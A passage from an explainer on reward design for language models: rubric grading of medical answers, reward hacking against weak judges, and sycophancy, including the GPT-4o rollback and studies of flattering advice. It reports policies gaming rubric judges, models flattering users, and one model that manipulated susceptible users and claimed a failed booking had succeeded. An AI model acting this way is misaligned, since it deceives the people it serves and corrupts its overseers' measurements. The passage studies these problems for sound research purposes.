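A developer can add variety to the objective. *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) measured how much each training answer differed from others for the same prompt, and gave more weight to good answers that were unusual, in DPO and a related method. The model's stories became more varied with little loss of quality. The method still needs a judgement of quality, because it applies the weighting among answers that readers already liked, and the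 developer has to choose how much quality to give up for variety.

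## Medical questions: experts write the marking criteria

Readers may never agree on what makes a good story, but a developer can write down a standard and ask judges only whether an answer meets it. Teachers have long used rubrics to mark essays, and *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the spread of rubrics from education to the evaluation and training of language models. Medicine seems well suited to rubrics because physicians share training and a body of evidence, and most other raters can't tell a safe answer from a dangerous one.

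### HealthBench

In May 2025 OpenAI released HealthBench, a test with 5,000 realistic conversations about health. OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who have practised in 60 countries, and it has 48,562 different marking criteria, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. The physicians helped write the criteria and checked the automatic marking against human judgement, according to National Law Review's *HealthBench*. The criteria cover accuracy, completeness, awareness of context, communication and following instructions.

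Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for things an answer should not do. A language model, GPT-4.1, decides whether the answer meets each one. The score is

HealthBench score = points for all criteria met / total positive points

For training, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a version that always lies between 0 and 1. It gives credit for avoiding the undesirable things:

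reward = (points for positive criteria met + points for negative criteria avoided) / total points, ignoring minus signs

As an invented example, suppose a user writes that their father has had crushing chest pain for twenty minutes. The rubric has four criteria:

- tells the user to call an ambulance now (+10)
- says what to do while waiting, such as keeping him at rest (+4)
- explains that this may be a heart attack (+2)
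- suggests that the pain is probably harmless (−8)

| Answer | HealthBench score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ambulance and rest | 14/16 = 88% | (14 + 8)/24 = 92% |
| Ambulance only | 10/16 = 63% | (10 + 8)/24 = 75% |
| Ambulance, rest and heart attack, but "probably harmless" | (16 − 8)/16 = 50% | 16/24 = 67% |

The two formulas always rank answers to the same prompt in the same order, because the second adds the same 8 points to every answer and divides by a larger total. Adding up points also rules out cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and every judge uses the same criteria. Judges can still disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion. In OpenAI's tests, agreement between physicians ranged from 55% to 75%, and agreement between physicians and the model fell in the same range.

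### Why physicians disagree

Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgements, each recording whether a physician thought an answer met a criterion. The judgements cover 34 criteria that apply to many conversations, and most cases had judgements from two physicians. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

That looks better than 55–75% agreement partly because many of the cases were easy and the physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time. Macro-F1, which gives equal weight to met and unmet criteria, ranged from 0.57 to 0.73 across HealthBench's themes. Two people who each said "met" at random 77% of the time would disagree in 35% of cases. The physicians' agreement therefore corresponds to a kappa of just under 0.4, about the same as for the pairs of chat answers in HelpSteer2.

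Borgohain and Mariathas then divided up the variance in the marks. Differences between physicians, such as how strict they generally are, account for 2.4% of it, and differences between criteria for 15.8%. The other 81.8% depends on the particular case. They treat this remainder as noise in physicians' judgement, but it also includes real differences between answers, where one plainly meets a criterion and another plainly doesn't. The disagreement rate implies that physicians' differences over the same case account for roughly 60% of the total variance, and real differences between answers for a little over 20%.

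Removing the marks of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 points, and the choice of criterion explained at most 7% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. A few unusual physicians or badly worded criteria therefore can't explain the disagreement.

The most informative result concerns 711 prompts for which physicians had separately agreed on whether the prompt involved uncertainty and, if so, what kind.

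| Kind of prompt | Cases in which physicians disagreed |
|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

Physicians' odds of disagreeing were 2.55 times as high when a prompt lacked context or was ambiguously worded, but genuine medical uncertainty did not change them. If physicians had no shared standard for questions the evidence doesn't settle, they should have disagreed more on those questions. They may not have because a good answer can simply explain that the question is open. But when someone asks whether a drug is safe without mentioning their age or other medicines, one physician may accept a general answer while another expects a question back. As with underspecified chat requests, the disagreement seems to come from an incomplete question rather than the lack of a shared standard.

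The evidence for this reading is limited. The kind of prompt explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas don't report a comparison that holds the criterion fixed, and physicians disagreed most (30%) over criteria about seeking context, which probably come up more often when context is missing. Some of the remaining disagreement may arise because individual physicians are inconsistent. No physician judged the same case twice, but Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-examining borderline breast biopsies repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

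### Training on rubrics

HealthBench was designed as a test, but a rubric score can also serve as a reward. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model with 7 billion parameters on about 20,000 medical prompts. For each prompt, GPT-4o used a reference answer to write a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria. The model being trained then wrote 16 answers per prompt, a smaller model scored them with the rubric, and training made the answers with above-average scores more probable.

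The best version scored up to 31% higher (relative) on HealthBench than a model trained on a judge's overall mark from 1 to 10 without a rubric. A similar experiment in science produced a relative gain of 7% on difficult multiple-choice questions. The second result matters because learning what rubrics tend to contain could raise a model's score on HealthBench, which itself uses rubrics, but not on multiple-choice questions.

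Another experiment, by Gunjal and colleagues, shows where the improvement came from. They trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others, changing only the information available to the judge when it gave each answer an overall mark.

| What the judge could consult | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
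| A rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

The weakest rubric beat the reference answer by only 0.3 points, although Gunjal and colleagues describe the difference as clear. A reference answer alone produced about two-thirds of the largest gain. Much of the benefit therefore comes from giving the judge medical information it lacked, which either a rubric or a reference answer can do. Rubrics written for each prompt did better than a fixed list of general criteria, such as "the response is concise".

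### Credit for criteria that answers don't meet

Mahmoud and colleagues examined what happens when training on rubrics continues longer. They trained the same policy with two judges, GPT-4o-mini (a cheap model that developers often use for this purpose) and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. At regular checkpoints, three leading models from different companies marked the answers with the same rubrics. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the majority of these three models on 83% of medical criteria, and GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92%.

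To detect reward hacking, Mahmoud and colleagues looked only at criteria for which the policy had gained credit since the previous checkpoint, 25 training steps earlier:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three reference judges reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
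| Strong | stayed at 15–21% | stayed at 19–28% |

By the end of the medical training run with the weak judge, almost two-thirds of the new credit was for criteria that no reference judge marked as met. This is probably because the policy had already gained most of the credit it could get by meeting the criteria, so further reward came mainly from the judge's mistakes. The share of mistaken credit rose similarly for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

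HealthBench scores showed overoptimisation with the weak judge. The score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200 and then fell to 27.7%, while the reward kept rising. With the strong judge, the score reached 31.9% and stayed close to that level.

Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, though the weak one made about seven times as many. In 36% of the mistakes, the criterion had several parts and the judge accepted an answer that met only some of them. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer only implied or left unsupported. In the other 29%, it accepted a point that was on the right topic but was not the specific one required.

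Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately made the judge flawed by adding a bonus for answers containing self-praise. A small model trained on HealthBench with this bonus scored 36.1, compared with 47.4 after training without it and 42.8 before training.

The reference judges are too expensive to consult throughout training, so Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that needs no judge. They have the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measure how much less probable those answers are when the rubric is removed. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to write such answers without the rubric. With the weak judge, the gap stopped shrinking partway through training. In every run, it was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the reference judges' marks were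 highest.

In the same test, the untrained policy earned a reward of 0.75 from the reference judges on medical questions when it could see the rubric, and 0.25 when it couldn't. Training with the weak judge never raised the score without the rubric above 0.38. The policy could already meet most of the criteria but couldn't predict which points the rubric would include.

### Criteria that reward mentioning things

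A policy that has no access to the rubric can score higher by covering every point the rubric might contain. This helps explain the most important result from Mahmoud and colleagues, which appeared even with the strong judge. The three reference judges preferred the trained medical model to the original on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they rated the answers without it.

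| Quality, rated from 1 to 7 without the rubric | Original | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics came from RubricHub, a large collection generated by language models. Mahmoud and colleagues found that 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that an answer meets by including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and 8.6% went to criteria about being correct or leaving something out. During training, answers came to meet more of the first kind (up from 27.6% to 42.5%) and slightly fewer of the second (down from 51.6% to 49.6%). The average answer grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

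*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a RubricHub rubric for a question about the age at which children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a common dislocation. One sentence could answer the question, and two of the 16 criteria ask for a brief, focused answer. But others require a section titled "Upper Age Limit", a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors, the exact phrase "ligament laxity", and two medical names for the condition, each used at least twice.

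Suppose that adding one more claim to an answer has a 20% chance of meeting a criterion worth 5 points and a 10% chance of being false. If no criterion covers the false claim, adding it gains 1 point on average with no risk of losing any. A general criterion against false statements only partly helps. Each criterion is either met or not, so the first false statement loses the answer those points and further ones lose nothing more.

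The data partly fit this account. For a given prompt, answers that met more of the "contains something" criteria were longer and made more false claims. But the share of claims that were false hardly changed, so the extra errors seem to come mostly from making more claims. Mahmoud and colleagues stress that these are correlations. They did not test the explanation directly by retraining the model on rubrics with more penalties.

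The judges without the rubric were also given criteria, in effect a short rubric with a different balance between coverage and accuracy. Their instructions defined the five qualities in the table, emphasized factual correctness, and required a long list with several errors to score below a short, accurate answer. The experiment shows that the verdict depends heavily on the criteria. It doesn't establish which verdict patients or doctors would share, because no physicians compared the two models.

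The conflict was milder on HealthBench prompts, where judges without the rubric still preferred the original model overall, but by 0.24 points instead of 1.02. Mahmoud and colleagues link this to HealthBench's rubrics, which give 22.5% of their weight to correctness and to things an answer should avoid. But the model had not trained on those rubrics, so their better balance could not have changed how it wrote, only how the judges with the rubric marked the answers.

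### Errors that no criterion covers

In the chest-pain example, an answer that recommends an ambulance and rest scores 92%. It would still score 92% if it also told the user to give the father a hundred times the normal dose of aspirin, because none of the four criteria concerns doses. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how often this happens in real medical rubrics.

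One dataset pairs answers from OpenAI's o3 model with copies in which another model inserted a single error and left the rest unchanged. The errors were of 13 types, including wrong doses, missed drug interactions, invented studies and advice to wait when a patient needs urgent care. Twelve clinical reviewers, five of them doctors, checked a sample of 117 pairs. In about 80% of their reviews, they said the error could change the diagnosis or treatment.

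The most common result was that both answers received the same score. Farrow and colleagues summarised the results with a pairwise version of AUROC, the share of pairs in which the original answer scores higher, with ties counted as half. Guessing would give 0.5, and the result was 0.599 on HealthBench and close to 0.5 on HealthBench Professional, a related test that averages only about two criteria per question. On HealthBench, the original scored higher in a majority of pairs for only three of the 13 error types. Wrong doses and wrong numerical thresholds were among the hardest errors to detect, although the reviewers strongly agreed that these could change treatment.

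More specific criteria help if they mention the fact the answer gets wrong. Farrow and colleagues also tested RubricHub-style rubrics on an older set of correct and false medical answers. Removing the criteria that check particular facts lowered the measure from 0.792 to 0.662 on the hardest pairs and raised the share of ties from 3.6% to 39%. But a rubric's author can list the facts a good answer should contain much more easily than every false claim an answer might add.

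Farrow and colleagues tried two remedies. First, they added a criterion for each of their error types. With these criteria, the judge caught 91% of invented studies and 62% of treatment errors, but it also flagged real studies as invented, especially those published after its training data ended. Writing the criteria also requires knowing in advance which types of error to look for.

The second remedy split each answer into separate claims and searched for evidence on each one. It flagged the inserted error in about 78% of 380 pairs that had tied under the rubric. It also flagged at least one claim in 55% of the original answers, but nobody checked whether those claims were wrong, so the rate of false alarms is unknown. Catching more errors may also mean more false alarms, as with the automatic critics that help people review code.

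Farrow and colleagues studied evaluation, not training, and real errors may differ from inserted ones. But if an error doesn't change the score, training on that score won't penalize the policy for making it.

### Leaving out criteria at random

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes rubric exploitation as overfitting to one fixed list. Yang and colleagues propose a remedy called rubric dropout, which ignores a random 30–50% of a prompt's criteria at each training step. A habit that satisfies only one criterion, such as opening every answer with a bulleted summary, then earns no reward when that criterion is dropped. They score all 16 answers to a prompt with the same shortened rubric, so the rewards remain comparable.

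The researchers trained models of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 training steps, a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, marked the models' answers to new prompts. The medical test used the hardest 1,000 HealthBench prompts, and the science test used questions about research. The table gives the stronger judge's marks for the largest model, which had 8 billion parameters.

| Criteria left out | Medicine: best | Medicine: steps 400–600 | Science: best | Science: steps 400–600 |
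|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout mainly slows the decline after the best point. A developer who could stop at that point would gain little from dropout, at least in medicine. Leaving out about 60% of the criteria gave a worse medical result than leaving out none, probably because the shortened rubrics covered too little.

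The medical gains are also uncertain because nearly every result comes from a single training run. The largest gain was 3 points, for a model with 4 billion parameters, which scored 23.2 with all the criteria and 26.2 with half of them left out. Yang and colleagues ran the second setting twice, and the other run scored 23.1. The 7-point gain in science is harder to attribute to chance.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria reward the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being left out, all three are left out together only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues group criteria with similar wording and drop each group as a unit. This raised late scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points in their reported comparisons.

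Dropout only removes criteria, so it can't help with errors that no criterion covers. The experiments don't measure such errors either, because the stronger judge also marked answers with rubrics.

### What the points leave undecided

A rubric specifies which points count and how much, whereas a pairwise comparison leaves this to each rater. A physician who disagrees with the rubric can object to a particular line. The rubric can also give judges facts they would not have known. For questions such as whether an answer recommends an ambulance, grading is almost mechanical.

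A rubric's total score is harder to defend than its individual criteria. Suppose the chest-pain rubric gains three more criteria worth 3 points each, for naming other symptoms, listing risk factors and describing what happens at the hospital. An answer that covers everything but also calls the pain "probably harmless" now earns 25 of 33 points, or 76%. One that says only to call an ambulance earns 18, or 55%. Before the change, the shorter answer scored higher. Each new criterion is reasonable, and a physician could approve all of them without noticing that together they outweigh a dangerous reassurance.

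Gunjal and colleagues found some evidence that giving each criterion fixed points loses information. They got their best results when the judge read the rubric and gave one overall mark, instead of adding up the criteria. Such a judge could lower the mark when a reassurance undermines the rest of the answer, but the developer then has to rely on the judge's overall assessment, which the rubric was supposed to replace.

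Physicians can also agree that an answer meets a criterion but disagree about whether the criterion belongs in the rubric or how many points it should carry. The 60,896 judgements don't measure either kind of disagreement. They also cover only 34 of HealthBench's 48,562 criteria, and most of the others apply to a single conversation. A developer could test the total scores by asking physicians who haven't seen the rubric to compare whole answers, including answers from a policy trained with the rubric. If they consistently preferred the higher-scoring answers, that would be better evidence of a shared medical standard than agreement on individual criteria.

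## Personal advice: the answer people like may not serve them

Physicians can write criteria for advice about chest pain because they have evidence on what helps, but nobody has comparable evidence on whether someone was wrong to miss a friend's wedding. The person asking may still know at once which of two replies they prefer. Even if that preference is clear, stable and widely shared, it can be a poor target for training, because people may like a reply that takes their side more than one that helps them. A model's tendency to flatter users, or to agree with them when it shouldn't, is called sycophancy.

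### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI had noticed the problem by 27 April and changed the model's system prompt that night. On 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

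The update combined several changes that had each looked useful alone, including better use of memory and fresher data. It also added a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies.

Before the release, tests on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their responses with those of other users. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they worried more about its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. The company trusted the users' response over the testers' unease and later called this the wrong decision.

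The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the problem because it also relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and usage. If users like flattery, a reward based on their approval will encourage it, and it will look like an improvement in a test that measures the same approval.

OpenAI established that the update made the model more sycophantic and that its tests missed this, but it was less sure of the cause. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, stated as fact that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The longer account, published on 2 May, is more cautious. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that the changes may together have tipped the model towards sycophancy. It believed they had weakened the main reward, which had held sycophancy in check, and said user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. Neither account reports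 an experiment that removed only the thumbs reward, so how much that reward contributed is unknown.

A simple calculation shows how an added reward could have this effect. Suppose the main reward scores an honest reply 1 point above a flattering one, while the thumbs reward scores the flattering reply 2 points higher. If the thumbs reward has weight w and the main reward has weight 1 − w, the honest reply leads by

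(1 − w) − 2w = 1 − 3w

At a weight of 30%, the honest reply scores 0.1 higher than the flattering one, and at 40% it scores 0.2 lower. This example assumes that the two replies start out equally likely and that β, the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model, is 0.05. Training then makes the honest reply 7 times as likely as the flattering one at 30%, but at 40% it makes the flattering reply 55 times as likely as the honest one.

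OpenAI then said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release checks and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the A/B results look good and the only evidence against the model is testers' judgement. It also planned to let volunteers try some versions early and to give long-term satisfaction more weight in training.

### How often raters and models favour agreement

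Researchers had suspected for years that human feedback encouraged sycophancy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five AI assistants in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. When a user replied to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", one of them, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

To see whether preferences could explain this, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a sycophantic reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained the error usually scored above the sycophantic reply, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also usually preferred the explained correction, but less often as the misconceptions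 got harder.

The 95% partly reflects an uneven comparison, because each sycophantic reply was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts and the bare correction gave no reasons. In a more informative test, Sharma and colleagues had a model write 4,096 replies to each misconception that were meant to be sycophantic, some of which corrected the user anyway. For the hardest misconceptions, a perfect judge could find a truthful reply about three-quarters of the time, but the reward model picked one only about a quarter of the time.

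More recent work distinguishes sycophancy from warranted agreement. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, wrote 3,298 messages designed to get a model to endorse a doubtful claim. They tested 14 models released between 2024 and early 2026 and counted how often each failed to challenge a claim that needed correction. Failure rates ranged from 0.2% to 48%, so some developers have nearly eliminated this behaviour, at least on this test. Models failed to challenge such claims more often when users seemed closed to disagreement (34% on average) than when they seemed open to it (14%).

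Adding a short profile of the user before the message raised the rate in every model, by 7 points on average and by 21 points in GPT-4o mini. Adding someone else's profile had little effect. This matters for personalised models, which need this kind of information to learn a user's tastes.

All such figures depend on the test used. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites evidence that models score quite differently when users phrase a view as a question instead of an assertion, and that researchers typically rely on automatic judges without checking them against human perception. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did check their automatic judge, which agreed with the majority judgment of three of the paper's authors on 92% of 299 examples.

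Preference training may also cause less sycophancy than Sharma's results suggest. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy after each stage of training in three open models, using three benchmarks. Before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after it. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. Changing only the preference data would therefore have left most of the sycophancy in these models. But none of the three was trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from its own users, so the reward that OpenAI added may still have increased sycophancy.

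### What flattering advice does to people

A Reddit user asked whether they had behaved badly by hanging their rubbish on a tree in a park with no bins. The top reply said visitors to such a park are supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o instead called the person's intention to clean up "commendable", The Decoder reports in an article on a study published in *Science*.

That study, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), examined 2,000 of the forum's posts in which the top reply judged the poster to be in the wrong. Eleven models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average. This result alone is weak evidence of flattery, because a model that guessed would side with the poster half the time. The comparison on general requests for advice is stronger evidence. Human advisers endorsed what the user had done or planned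 to do in 39% of replies that took a clear position, and the models did so much more often.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the poster in one of four such conflicts and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows how ratings after approval differed from ratings after disapproval, on scales from 1 to 7.

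| Rating | Imagined conflict (804 people) | Imagined conflict (801 people) | Own conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I was in the right" | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Would use the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Approval made people surer of themselves and less willing to apologise or change, and they rated the approving reply higher. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval. Telling people that a reply came from an AI lowered their trust in it but not its influence.

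The experiments don't show that approval led people to the wrong conclusion about their own conflicts. According to a 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, one chatbot was told to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite, whatever the user had done. Some participants may have been right, and the disapproving chatbot may have talked them into apologies they didn't owe. The imagined conflicts at least have an outside standard, the forum's verdict.

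The researchers also didn't test a reply between these extremes, such as one that sympathises with the user's frustration and then explains how the friend probably felt. People might like such a reply as much as flattery, in which case developers would have less reason to choose between pleasing users and helping them. The researchers measured people's intentions right after the conversation, not what they did later.

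### Judging a stranger's conversation or one's own

A paid rater who reads a stranger's conversation gains nothing from hearing that the stranger was right, but has to guess at the facts. Sharma's crowdworkers were strangers to the person with the misconception, and the researchers expected this to make the crowdworkers' judgements more reliable. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings come from users themselves, who know more about the situation but also have a stake in the verdict.

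Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared three sets of preference data collected in different ways. When a message contained a claim, a language model graded how much each of the two replies agreed with the user. The table shows the share of pairs in which people chose the reply that agreed more with the user, minus the share in which they chose the one that agreed less.

| Preference data | Who chose | All claims | Mistaken moral or personal claims |
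|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's early assistant data | Crowdworkers in the role of a user | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors using their own prompts | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Recruited raters in five countries | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

The preference for agreement was weak overall, and much of it came from cases where the user was right. But when users were mistaken about morals or other people, visitors to Chatbot Arena strongly favoured agreement, while the Community Alignment raters slightly favoured the less agreeable reply. This may be because people find it harder to accept correction than to watch others receive it. The three groups also saw different prompts and answers, which could explain the result instead. In Cheng's experiments, people who only imagined being in a conflict preferred the approving reply at least as much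 as those who discussed their own. A direct test would have users and strangers rate the same conversations.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studies the effects of training a model directly on users' approval. Some of the simulated users gave a thumbs-up to replies that encouraged them in harmful choices, and the model learned to give such encouragement. In another task, it told users that a booking had succeeded when it had failed, which they could not see.

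When only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from cues in the conversation and treated nearly everyone else normally. The harmful behaviour would therefore barely change an average over all users. The trained model often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Filtering the training data with LLM judges helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. The simulation described the susceptible users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, which made the cues fairly obvious, and real users may be harder to tell apart. Williams and colleagues argue only that some real people plausibly give such feedback.

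### Rating advice after its consequences

One alternative to immediate approval is to ask users again once they know how things turned out. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) explains why this should help. A chatbot can raise users' expectations, and therefore their immediate ratings, by exaggerating, but ratings given in hindsight depend on what actually happened.

Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution and none of those on offer has it. A suitable purchase is worth 1, an unsuitable one −1, and no purchase 0. If a chatbot falsely claims that one set qualifies and the shopper is 90% sure it is telling the truth, the purchase seems to be worth

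0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8

An honest reply leads to no purchase, which is worth 0, so the lie gets the higher immediate rating. Once the television arrives, the lie is worth −1, while the honest reply is still worth 0.

Waiting for deliveries would slow training, so Liang and colleagues had a language model simulate the outcome, then had another model, standing in for the user, rate the conversation. They trained one chatbot on these hindsight ratings and another on immediate ratings, and tested both with 200 people on shopping tasks.

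| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the choice | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

People could barely tell the two chatbots apart during the conversation, although one served them far better. The result also shows that a developer can improve outcomes without making users noticeably less satisfied at the time.

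Personal advice is harder to check than whether a television has 8K resolution. Someone who ends a relationship on a chatbot's advice may need years to judge the decision, and will never see how the alternative would have gone. Good advice can also turn out badly by chance. Averaging over many users reduces the effect of luck, but following up with them is expensive, and those who reply may differ from those who don't.

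Simulating the outcomes of advice avoids the wait for real ones, but the simulator has to predict how a friend or partner will react. If it predicts that apologies nearly always work, the chatbot will learn to recommend them. Hindsight ratings seem the least paternalistic alternative because users still judge how their own lives turned out, but when outcomes are simulated, users are rating what the developer's model predicted.

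### Considered judgement and wellbeing

A developer could instead aim for what users would prefer after thinking it over. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, an outside commentary on the rollback, objects to thumbs ratings and A/B tests partly because they reward things "we wouldn't endorse on reflection". A developer might ask people to rate a reply again the next day, or to read the other person's side of the conflict before rating the reply. This would take days instead of years and add a few minutes to each rating.

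However, reflection may not be enough if users don't realise that a reply is flattering. Cheng's participants described the approving and disapproving chatbots as objective about equally often. The developer also has to decide what counts as proper reflection, and that can become paternalistic. If people still prefer the flattering reply after a day's thought, a developer who asks them to think harder is no longer deferring to their judgement.

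LLM judges with written criteria would be cheaper, but well-meant criteria can reintroduce flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write rubrics for values such as supportiveness. The rubric for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each of 20 values, they trained a small model on rubrics that emphasised the value and on rubrics that emphasised its opposite. Emphasising the value produced more inappropriate agreement in all 20 cases, by 3 points on average. The researchers had chosen these values because they expected this effect, and 20 values picked at random gave mixed results.

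Measured wellbeing goes further and drops users' verdicts on the advice altogether. A developer could give two versions of a model to random groups and survey their satisfaction with life months later. OpenAI's pledge to weight long-term satisfaction is a step in this direction, though satisfaction with a chatbot is still approval. The main difficulty is that advice is a small part of anyone's life. A common rule for the number of people needed in each group is

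16 × (standard deviation / difference to detect)²

If life satisfaction has a standard deviation of 2 points on a ten-point scale, detecting a difference of 0.05 takes about 26,000 people per group. If a model lowered satisfaction by a full point for 2% of its users and didn't affect the rest, the average would fall by 0.02, and detecting that would take 160,000 people per group. A company the size of OpenAI could run such a study, but OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in under a year, so the results might arrive after the version studied had been replaced. The method is suitable for occasional checks on a whole model, but it can't supply a reward for each reply.

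Wellbeing is also the most paternalistic of these standards, because someone else decides what a good life consists of. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) adapts an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. A model trained to raise his wellbeing would discourage him from pursuing that ambition.

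### Advice that changes the person who judges it

The poet's rating of the advice would also depend on when he was asked, so whoever collects it has to choose a time. If his assistant encourages him and he becomes a poet, he will come to dislike the life he once wanted and regret the advice he would have approved of earlier.

Carroll and colleagues study this with a simple model in which an assistant can change what a person values. Bob starts out not wanting to see conspiracy theories, and being shown one is worth −100 to him. But seeing one turns him into a believer, and from then on each is worth +100. After three, the total is

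−100 + 100 + 100 = 100

An assistant trained to maximise Bob's ratings as he gives them will therefore convert him, and one trained on his final opinion has an even stronger incentive to do so. Hindsight ratings share this weakness. Liang's method keeps a chatbot from getting higher ratings by creating false expectations about an outcome, but it assumes that the user's values stay fixed. In Cheng's experiments, a single conversation changed how people saw their own conduct before they rated the adviser. When people form a preference while rating a reply, the reply can help shape that preference.

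Relying on people's original values also has drawbacks. If a user starts with an unhealthy habit of thought, the assistant would reinforce it, even if the user would later have questioned it themselves. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each either leaves room for unwanted influence or makes the assistant too cautious. The strictest objective allows only behaviour that every version of the person would consider at least as good as having no assistant, which in Bob's case means the assistant does nothing.

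They remain cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without having solved this problem. A person may also like some features of advice both before and after it changes their mind. Cheng's flattering replies mentioned the other person in the conflict less often than the disapproving ones did. A reply about the missed wedding could describe how the friend probably felt and let the user decide who was right. Raters could check for that description without judging the conflict themselves, though a user who only wanted comfort might still give the reply a thumbs-down.

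## Research: the worth of an answer is known late or disputed

Advice on what to study may take years to prove good or bad. But other scientists assess such choices before the results are in, as reviewers, editors and members of grant panels. A developer who wants to train a model to choose research directions, assess arguments or propose theories has to know whether these scientists share a standard, and whether it predicts how the research turns out.

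### What a proof checker can't reward

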